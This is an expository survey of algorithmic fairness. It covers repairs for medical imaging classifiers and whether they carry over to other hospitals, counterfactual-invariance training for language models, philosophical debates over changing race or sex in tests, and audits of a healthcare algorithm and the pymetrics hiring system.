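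Even with correct labels, two validation images per rare cell are too few to choose between settings. Accuracy in each cell can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right half the time in a cell has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is over 99%.

Delzer and Bender saw this problem in one version of the hair-colour task. P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied after the network's first layer, but its accuracy on the much larger test set was highest when it was applied after the sixth. Group DRO and last-layer retraining were less affected because they had few settings to tune.

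### Fair at home, unfair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether repairs carry over to other hospitals, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who compared gender swaps with paraphrases.) They trained 3,456 classifiers on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points.

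The tasks were to detect effusion, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or "no finding" (a normal image). The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. The methods were ordinary training, rebalancing, Group DRO, DANN, CDANN, and averaging the network's weights over training.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups of patients. They used the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", since a false positive there means the classifier missed an illness. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was as large as 30 percentage points.

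Classifiers that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The p-values imply that each correlation is based on about 25 to 35 data points, far fewer than 3,456. The correlations are still strong, and they are consistent with the classifiers using these attributes as shortcuts, but they don't prove it, because a classifier can encode an attribute without relying on it.

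In Boston, ordinary classifiers had a gap of 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients in how often they missed an enlarged heart. The repair methods Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Classifiers with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, whatever the task and attribute. Fairness elsewhere was much harder to predict from fairness in Boston. When the task was detecting effusion and the attribute was age, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98, so the fairest classifiers in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. When the task was detecting a collapsed lung and the attribute was sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so classifiers with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger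 ones elsewhere.

Fairness at the original site and fairness at other sites were negatively correlated in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and had a positive correlation below 0.5 in three. In the other eight, fairness at the original site predicted fairness at other sites reasonably well. Only one of the outside collections, from Stanford, recorded race, so the eight combinations that involve race compare Boston with only one other hospital.

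Yang and colleagues explain the failures by splitting the gap at a new hospital into parts:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate.

Removing a shortcut changes the gap between groups at the hospital where the classifier was trained, but much of the gap at a new hospital depends on that hospital's patients and equipment. In one example, a classifier trained at Stanford to recognise "no finding" had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of about 3 points. The Stanford images alone did not contain enough information to calculate those changes.

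### Who gains when a gap closes?

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of sick men and 30% of sick women. One repair lowers the women's rate to 10%, and another raises the men's to 30%. Both close the gap, but the second, which researchers call levelling down, helps no one.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) criticises fairness methods that equalise rates regardless of how well the model performs. It suggests having experts decide which causal links between an attribute and the data are unfair, then judging a model by its accuracy on data without those links. Raising the men's error rate would not improve a model by that standard. A hospital could find the standard hard to apply, because the data may have to be hypothetical.

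The Boston study provides some evidence against simple levelling down, because the repairs narrowed the gaps without much loss of AUC in the group where it was lowest. But AUC doesn't show how many patients in each group a classifier misses at a given threshold. To find out who gained, a hospital would need each group's error rates before and after the repair.

The repairs had other drawbacks. For "no finding", classifiers with smaller error-rate gaps between groups had larger calibration gaps. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts this kind of conflict. Classifiers with smaller error-rate gaps also had lower average precision, which is higher when more of the patients a classifier flags really have the label.

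### Should a network forget the attribute?

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules that a developer with data from only one hospital could use to choose a classifier. They applied each rule to the Boston data, considering only classifiers whose AUC was close to the best, and measured the chosen classifier's gap in 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Choosing the classifier whose features revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap in the outside collections.

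The reported p-values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which overstates the evidence. With 42 results on each side, the rank test used could not give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. The p-values seem to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, so drawing more samples would make the p-values even smaller. They are little help in judging whether the rule would work at a hospital outside the study.

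Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give a reason not to take this advice too far. If a network's features contain no information about the group, its predictions must satisfy demographic parity. When disease rates differ, this forces the classifier to make mistakes:

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in disease rates.

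If half of older patients and a tenth of younger ones have a disease, a classifier whose features hide age group must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 40 percentage points, however clear the images are. Hiding age group only among patients with the same label avoids this problem and implies equalized odds, which means that both groups have the same true positive and false positive rates.

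Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of hiding, using a method that removes the information more completely than most. These are results from three of their datasets, with the gap in equalized odds first and the AUC in brackets:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group hidden overall | Group hidden within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.28 (0.89) | 0.40 (0.79) | 0.08 (0.86) |
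| Dutch (census records) | 0.05 (0.90) | 0.31 (0.71) | 0.03 (0.89) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.67) | 0.28 (0.85) |

Hiding the group overall widened the gap and lowered the AUC in all three. Hiding it within each label narrowed the gap in two of them, but Parikh and colleagues found that this can involve levelling down. Hiding the group within each label can also conceal real medical differences, because if the sick patients in one group are more severely ill, the network has to give them the same range of features as the milder cases in the other.

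These findings are compatible with DANN's success at other hospitals. Parikh and colleagues report that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target, and suggest that this failure explains the benefits found in earlier work. DANN may therefore have helped by making the network rely less on demographics without erasing information it needed. This is plausible, but the chest X-ray study did not test it.

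In theory, hiding the group within each label is also better than hiding it overall when disease rates differ between hospitals, because only the first approach guarantees that equal error rates carry over. The guarantee requires that, within each group, sick patients look the same at both hospitals and so do healthy ones. Yang and colleagues found that images as well as disease rates differed between hospitals, so this condition may not hold in practice.

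### Training language models to give equal answers

A language model writes whole answers, so developers can't just compare its error rates. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, researchers at Meta address this with 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Black or white person, or a woman or a man. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the answers should be equivalent. In 379, such as requests for notable female or male film-makers, they should differ. In the other 466, equivalent or different answers are both reasonable.

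Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The Meta researchers found that their reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher, on average, when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black one, or a man instead of a woman.

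A constant preference like this does no harm, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. But answers first written for a white person scored 0.33 points higher with the white version of the prompt, while those first written for a Black person scored only 0.15 points higher. So the reward model, on top of the constant preference, gave higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and training passes that preference on to the language model.

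To counter this, the researchers compared both sets of answers under the same prompt. For prompts x and x′, with answers y and y′, they added a penalty of

½(average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½(average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))²,

where r is the reward and τ swaps words such as "she" and "he". The penalty is zero if the answers written for each group would score equally well, on average, for the same person. It doesn't punish harmless differences in wording. The researchers applied it only to pairs that should receive equivalent answers.

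They tested the method on a small model with 4 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model's answers more helpful but less equal. The new method made them about as helpful, and other language models acting as judges rated its answers the most even-handed of the five methods tested. The reward model still scored answers written for the group in the prompt 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, a smaller gap than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The judges' ratings were noisy, with agreement beyond chance of only 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

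A simpler method trained the model towards the same next-word probabilities for both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, one model trained this way directed a Black user to churches and community workshops and a white user to a financial adviser. Fairness on one kind of test did not make the model fair on another, just as classifiers that were fair in Boston were not always fair at other hospitals.

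None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning. When the training data also included prompts whose answers should differ, the new method still improved the judges' ratings on pairs that should get equivalent answers. It also kept the quality of answers that should differ close to its starting level, while ordinary training lowered it. But on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups grew as large as it did with ordinary training. The new method also did worse than ordinary training on multiple-choice questions where the right answer depends on a real difference between groups.

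## What does it mean to change a person's race or sex in a test?

A test that changes "Black" to "white" in a prompt leaves the rest of the person's description the same. If the person had been of another race, much else about them might also have been different, such as where they grew up, which schools they attended and how much their family earned. Researchers disagree about whether such a test measures an effect of race and, if it doesn't, what it does measure.

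### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that includes these earlier effects. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute. A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other recorded attributes, and U is the background factors that nothing in the model affects. A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and recalculating everything that depends on it. Both sides describe the same real person, for whom A = a. The calculation follows the same three steps (infer, set, regenerate) as the structural causal models behind edited X-rays.

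Suppose a law school uses an entrance exam, and a causal model of the results has the form

score = 70 − 8 × Black + u,

where "Black" is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones. The 8 points are the effect of worse-funded schools, and u is everything else that affects the score. One Black applicant scored 68, so u = 68 − 70 + 8 = 6. According to the model, the same applicant would have scored 76 if white.

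The school could admit everyone who scores at least 70, or it could admit everyone whose u is at least 0, which means comparing applicants with the average for their own race.

| Admission rule | Actual applicant | Only the word for race changed (score still 68) | Race changed in the causal model (score 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 70 | Reject | Reject | Admit |
| u of at least 0 | Admit (u = 6) | Reject (u = −2) | Admit (u = 6) |

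The first rule passes the word swap and fails the causal test, while the second does the opposite. A system designed to satisfy one test can therefore fail the other, so a word swap is not a rough version of counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues built a predictor like the second rule from data on 21,790 American law students. It predicted first-year grades using only the parts of students' exam scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a predictor that left out only race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. The researchers believed that the first-year grades were biased too, so a larger error in predicting them may not mean a worse estimate of ability.

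The answer depends heavily on the causal model. The average gap would still be 8 points if poor schooling lowered the scores of half of Black applicants by 16 points and didn't affect the rest. This applicant would then have scored either 68 or 84 if white, and we couldn't tell which from the data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not show which set is right.

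The definition also rules out some decisions that most people would call fair. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, gives the example of a licensing authority that tests people's driving. A severe visual impairment, which is a protected disability, makes people drive worse, so their predicted accident rate would have been lower without it. Beigang would let a protected attribute affect a prediction as much as it affects the real outcome, but no more. If an impairment raises the risk of an accident by 20 percentage points, it could raise the predicted risk by up to 20 points.

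Beigang's rule works well for driving licences but less well for loans. Kusner and colleagues discuss people who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. The rule would let a lender count that extra risk against them, which counterfactual fairness would forbid.

### Applications that differ only in the name

Social scientists faced a similar problem when they tested employers. In a résumé audit, researchers send out invented applications with randomly assigned names and count the replies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes Bertrand and Mullainathan's well-known 2004 audit, in which applications with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview than those with Black-sounding names. A better résumé also made more difference for the white-sounding names.

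Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the result. To call it racial discrimination, they also need a view of what discrimination is. The usual view is that an employer discriminates directly against someone only if the employer treats that person worse because of their race, meaning that the employer would have treated them better if their race, and nothing else, had been different. The researchers change the name and interpret the employer's response as a response to race.

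A name can convey more than race. An employer who reads "Lakisha" might also guess the applicant's class, neighbourhood or schooling, and reject her because of that guess. A baseline edit that swaps two names from the same group doesn't separate race from class. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, defends résumé audits but concedes that his account can't separate the two either. He thinks the methods of sociologists and historians may be better suited to that question.

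Researchers could use names that suggest different classes within one race. This would show whether employers respond to class, but it would separate class from race only if employers think of them as separate.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Many statisticians accept the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which means that a cause must be something an experimenter could change, at least in principle. Nobody can change an applicant's race on the day of an interview, and by then race has already influenced many of the facts an experimenter would want to hold fixed. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all at once.

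Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this debate misses the real difficulty. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and gets a $50,000 bank loan without identification or collateral. The sketch shows that an experimenter can change the signs of race, but she objects that race is more than its signs.

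Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view, common among social scientists, that racial categories are social and not biological. Slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and jobs made certain physical features important, and institutions still give those features meaning. If race consists of these social relations, an experimenter can't remove them and still have race left to test. She compares the attempt to measuring the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay while holding history, language and institutions fixed.

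The same problem arises in how employers read résumés. Two résumés can list the same credentials, but an employer may interpret those credentials differently depending on the applicant's perceived race. The employer is then comparing two applicants who seem to differ in more than race.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that causation alone cannot make an act discriminatory. On this view, an employer who rejects people because they have freckles is irrational but isn't discriminating, because freckles don't mark a social hierarchy. "Discrimination" is what philosophers call a thick ethical concept, one that both describes an act and judges it, as "cowardice" does. Applying it requires an account of what the social category is and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated.

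She thinks audits can still provide strong evidence of discrimination, because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response whatever their race. That moral belief is already part of an audit's design, because choosing what to match means deciding what the people being audited may fairly take into account. In one audit of car dealers, Ayres and Siegelman matched the buyers on age, education, attractiveness and clothing, gave them similar rented cars and had them follow a script.

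Sex provides a clearer example of how matching can go wrong. If a man and a woman attend an interview in identical dresses, only the man is breaking a social rule. The employer could be reacting to his sex or to his unconventional clothing. Dressing him in a suit would avoid this problem, but then the two applicants' clothes would differ.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar argument to algorithms. They consider the views that race is a biological trait, that it doesn't exist, and that it is a social construct. They conclude that perhaps only the biological view allows a program to change a person's race and nothing else, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated.

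Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that many statements about what would have happened are too vague to be true or false. In one of their examples, an algorithm denies a loan to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000, and would have approved it if she had earned $60,000. If she had not been Latina but had earned the same income, she would still have been denied, but if discrimination has held down her pay and she would otherwise have earned $60,000, she would have got the loan. Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to state what they take race to be, what they are holding fixed and why.

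That is sound advice, but they wrongly describe counterfactual fairness as assuming that everything else about the person remains the same. A word swap does assume this, but Kusner and colleagues' definition holds fixed only what race does not affect. Kasirzadeh and Smart's question about how anyone knows what race affects is a stronger objection to the definition.

### Changing what the employer sees

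Several researchers have tried to define what an audit measures without assuming that anyone can change race alone. Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed that the experiment changes the decision-maker's perception of race. An experimenter can change that perception at a definite time, after the applicant's schooling and work history, so it makes sense to hold those fixed. This definition also fits the usual complaint against an employer, who is responsible for how they read an application but perhaps not for everything that happened to the applicant earlier.

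Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving race also involves forming other beliefs. In their example, a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges perceives the suspect as Black, and beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record may come with that perception. Researchers often hold income and criminal record fixed to isolate the effect of race. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, this removes part of the effect they want to measure.

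Researchers might have a good reason to remove the effect of presumed criminality. For example, they may think that a prosecutor can fairly consider a criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a moral reason and that researchers should say so. A defender of the perception view could accept this and count every belief that the perception triggers. The audit would then measure a total effect, which is useful even if nobody can divide it into the effects of race, class and presumed criminality.

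Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes features such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name. An experimenter can change some of the sticks but not the whole bundle. Two audits might disagree because one changed a name and the other an accent, so researchers should report which part they changed.

Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of traits, but Weinberger objects that they don't explain what makes something part of the bundle, and that a name is a proxy for race, not a part of it. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one trait may change what the others mean. Mossé and colleagues think this matters less in a small experiment. An audit that flooded a city with applications from Jamals could change what the name "Jamal" suggests to employers, but a few résumés would not.

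### Names as signals

In Weinberger's own account, a name is a signal that carries information about race to the employer:

race → name → invitation to interview.

The experimenter changes the name on a job application to one the applicant might have had if they were of another race. The applicant's race doesn't change, but the employer receives the information that would normally come with a different race. Any resulting difference in the employer's response is an effect of race, because employers respond to the name as a sign of race and not for its own sake.

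Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Authenticity affects the price only because people value it, but it is still distinct from the label in the catalogue. Similarly, race can be a social construct without being identical to its signals.

Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. She argues that someone who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social hierarchy. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner would still be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently. He thinks Kohler-Hausmann confuses what discrimination is with how to detect it.

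The method works best when one signal carries most of the information. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original and asked why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so the same smile had a different meaning when a man played Clinton. Weinberger says that when almost every gesture signals gender, there may be no meaningful answer to how much of the reaction gender caused.

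Mossé and colleagues worry that this approach has to treat schooling, wealth and social position as signals of race too. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view Kohler-Hausmann rejects.

### Race as a summary of other attributes

Mossé and colleagues propose a solution based on causal abstraction, a way of describing the same system at two levels of detail. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. "Because it is crimson" and "because it is red" are both correct explanations. Changing the object from red to blue always changes its exact shade too, but its being red is still a cause of the peck.

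In their model, race is related to names, appearance, ancestry and social position as "red" is to its shades. Changing race means changing some of these attributes enough to change the category. Race and these attributes belong in separate causal models, so neither model has to represent race as independent of the attributes that make it up.

This works only if different ways of changing the category have about the same effect. The bird has to stop pecking both when crimson becomes cyan and when scarlet becomes turquoise. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé might affect employers differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. If the effects are very different, race has no single effect to report. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race meets this condition, even approximately.

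They also say that researchers need a moral reason for comparing two particular groups. A Jamal with the same résumé as Greg may be unusual among the Jamals who apply for jobs. The comparison still matters if the two applicants deserve equal treatment, but it may show little about applicants with more typical histories. So the model provides an answer to the claim that race can't be a cause, but it leaves much of Kohler-Hausmann's moral argument intact.

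Researchers can also look for unfairness without changing anyone's race. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) hold race fixed and ask what else would have to be different for a person to get another result. In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but hires people in the minority only if they are qualified. Comparing what applicants from each group would need to get the job reveals the unfairness. Researchers still need a causal model, and they have to decide which attributes a person could be expected to change.

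### One word in one application

Suppose a classifier reads short descriptions of job applicants, and the employer interviews anyone who scores at least 0.60. "A Black accountant with ten years' experience" scores 0.58. When an auditor changes "Black" to "white", the score rises to 0.64. Paraphrasing the description changes the score by no more than 0.01, and the classifier always gives the same text the same score.

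An auditor can't see how a human employer would have responded to the same application under a different name, so audits of employers compare averages. With a classifier, the auditor can run both versions, so the changed word certainly caused the gap of 0.06. The views differ on what that gap represents.

| View | What the 0.06 measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The direct effect of the stated race, with experience held fixed | Whether race had already affected the applicant's experience |
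| Race as social relations | The response to a sign of race | Whether "ten years' experience" means the same in both texts, and whether the difference is wrong |
| Perceived race | The effect of everything the classifier associates with the word | How much of this is about class or other attributes |
| Bundle of sticks | The effect of one part of race, the explicit label | The effects of names, neighbourhoods and other parts |
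| Signals | The effect of race through this word | Whether real applications contain this signal |
| Causal abstraction | The effect of race, if other ways of changing it have similar effects | Whether they do |

On the signal view, an auditor should check whether real applicants state their race. If they never do, the auditor should change names or colleges instead, because the classifier won't see a stated race in use. Causal abstraction suggests changing names and colleges separately. If a new name moved the score by 0.01 and a new college moved it by 0.15, it would be misleading to report that race moved it by 0.06.

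The perception view needs some adjustment because a classifier has no beliefs. The closest equivalent is the associations it learned between the word and other features of the text. Under Bynum and colleagues' approach, a tester would keep the word "Black" and look for the smallest other change, perhaps an extra year of experience, that raises the score to 0.60, which the white accountant's text already reaches.

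Changing a person's sex in a test can require an auditor to choose between keeping the partner's sex the same and keeping the couple's sexual orientation the same. For example, "he lives with his husband" could become "she lives with her husband", which makes the couple heterosexual, or "she lives with her wife", which keeps the couple same-sex but changes the partner. The classifier may score the two versions differently, but the scores can't determine which edit is the right test of sex discrimination. The US Supreme Court divided over a similar choice in 2020.

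Several conclusions hold on every view. The classifier relies on the word "Black" in this text, and the employer would interview the accountant if the text said "white". If the auditor finds consistently lower scores for "Black" across many applications, the employer has a problem to fix, whether or not anyone has measured the effect of race itself. The edit can't show how the applicant would have fared after a whole life as a white person.

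An unchanged score would not have shown that the system was free of racial discrimination. The law school that admits everyone with a score of at least 70 would pass any test that swaps the word for race, even though in the causal model it rejects the applicant because of unequal schooling. Mossé and colleagues point out that a null result can rule out discrimination only if the researchers have tested every comparison that matters morally. They add that an audit of interview invitations would miss discrimination in the interview itself.

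Calling the difference unfair also requires a reason why the two texts should get the same score. Few people would dispute that two accountants with the same experience should be scored equally. The case for equal scores is less clear when the texts contain an insult aimed at only one group, or mention a disease that is more common in one sex. Kohler-Hausmann, Weinberger, and Mossé and colleagues all accept that moral judgement helps determine which comparison to make, although they disagree about whether race is a cause.

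Counterfactual tests don't settle how far an employer is responsible for disadvantages that came before the application. Greiner and Rubin's approach leaves these disadvantages out, while counterfactual fairness includes them. An employer who ignored race but gave full weight to experience could therefore still fail a counterfactual fairness test if discrimination had kept the applicant from getting more experience.

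## What do these tests establish about a deployed system?

In the earlier hiring example, an accountant would have got an interview if the application had said "white" instead of "Black". This shows how one model responded to one pair of texts. Whether Black applicants lose jobs as a result also depends on other factors, including what real applications say and how recruiters use the scores.

### From an edited input to a person

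| Step | How the inference can fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Real applications never contain the edited word | A sample of real applications |
| Model | The employer runs a newer version or different settings | The exact version and settings in use |
| Threshold | Few applicants score close to the cut-off | The cut-off and the applicants' scores |
| Surrounding system | Another program filters or combines the scores | The whole system's output for both versions of an input |
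| Human decision | Recruiters overrule the model, perhaps more often for one group | Decisions recorded next to the scores |
| Outcome | The score predicts something other than what the decision is for | What happened to people afterwards, measured separately from the label |

A counterfactual test that finds no bias can mislead, because even if editing the input doesn't change the model's output, a later step in the deployed system can still treat two groups differently.

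Changing the threshold alone can change the ratio of two groups' selection rates. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If an employer sets a cut-off that selects half of the higher-scoring group, it selects 42% of the other group, a ratio of 0.84. If the cut-off selects 2% of the higher-scoring group, it selects 1.2% of the other, a ratio of 0.60. The model and the results of every edit test on its scores are the same in both cases. The ratio can also change when the model is used at a new site, because different people apply there.

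### Two models with opposite results

Suppose a model selects every applicant from one district and nobody else. In group A, 60% of applicants live there, compared with 30% in group B. Each application names the applicant's group, but the model ignores it, so editing that word never changes the decision. The flip rate is therefore zero, even though the model selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

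Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe the usual American method for comparing such rates, the four-fifths rule. The lower selection rate divided by the higher one is the impact ratio. A difference counts as adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, meaning that z is at least 1.96 in

z = (s_A − s_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)).

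Here s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The district model has an impact ratio of 0.5. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 4.3, so the difference counts as adverse impact. With 20 in each group, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.9, so the difference doesn't count as adverse impact.

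The ratio does not show that the model is unfair. A volunteer fire service might have a good reason to want people who live nearby, but an accountancy firm probably wouldn't. If qualified accountants in each group are as likely to live in the district as the group's other applicants, the model rejects 40% of qualified applicants in group A and 70% in group B. Editing the district would reveal the rule at once, but an auditor would have to think of trying it, and would need data on where applicants live to know whom the rule affects.

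The second model uses a test that underestimates group B by 10 points. Qualified applicants in group A score 70 on average and unqualified ones 50. In group B the averages are 60 and 40. Each of these four sets of scores has a standard deviation of 10. A single cut-off of 60 would reject 16% of qualified applicants in group A and 50% in group B. The model therefore uses a cut-off of 60 for group A and 50 for group B, which is one of the repairs Hardt and colleagues proposed. It rejects 16% of qualified applicants and accepts 16% of unqualified ones in both groups.

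Changing the group word changes the decision for everyone who scores between 50 and 60. If half of the applicants in each group are qualified, 24% of applicants score in that range.

| | District model | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate when the group word changes | 0% | 24% |
| Selection rates, groups A and B | 60% and 30% | 50% and 50% |
| Qualified applicants rejected, groups A and B | 40% and 70% | 16% and 16% |

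An auditor who ran only the edit test would approve the first model and reject the second. Comparing error rates would lead to the opposite verdict. The edit test assumes that the two versions of an application deserve the same answer, which is doubtful for the second model. An applicant who scores 55 has a 73% chance of being qualified if they are in group B and 27% if they are in group A. Someone could still object that an employer should never judge individuals by their group's average, even to correct a faulty test.

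### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Editing a patient's race could not have exposed the fault in the care-management algorithm described earlier, because race was not among its inputs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found the fault by working with a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, and could compare these with patients' later costs and health.

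The hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Their costs hardly differed. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

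Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so patients with similar costs differed in health. An auditor who edited a patient's past spending would see the score change, which is correct behaviour for a model that predicts spending. The auditor would need a separate measure of health to show that spending is the wrong target.

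To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which no model could know in advance. The models the researchers trained themselves are a better guide to what changing the label could achieve. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions.

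The hospital's records also covered the step where doctors chose patients for the program. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the p-value for this difference was 0.83, so the difference is not evidence that they corrected any. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

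Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased* reports that the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, suggesting that it was not peculiar to one hospital. The original study did not establish how much healthier the overlooked patients would have been with the extra care. Like the hospitals, the researchers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

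### Selection rates in 1,746 jobs

Bommasani and colleagues examined a deployed hiring system run by the company pymetrics, which gave them records of about 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022, covering 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from randomly chosen people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

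The games contain no mention of race that an auditor could edit, so the researchers compared selection rates. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had earlier pooled the data the same way and found no adverse impact.

Pooling can hide a problem in a particular job. Suppose two positions each have 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants:

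| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Second position | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Both together | 50% | 55% | 0.91 |

Only the first position has adverse impact, and combining the positions hides it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, limiting the analysis to those with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group in those positions, they would have received about 40,800 more recommendations.

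These numbers are strong evidence of what pymetrics recommended, but they don't show who got a job. Employers used the recommendations in different ways, and some saw five grades instead of a yes or no. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection because positions averaged 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. That is reasonable, although they had no hiring records to check it against. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected. That is likely, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

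They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work. They couldn't tell whether the games served a business purpose, or whether another test would have served that purpose with less effect on Black and Asian applicants. The study is therefore a reason to investigate those 82 positions, but it does not prove illegal discrimination in any of them.

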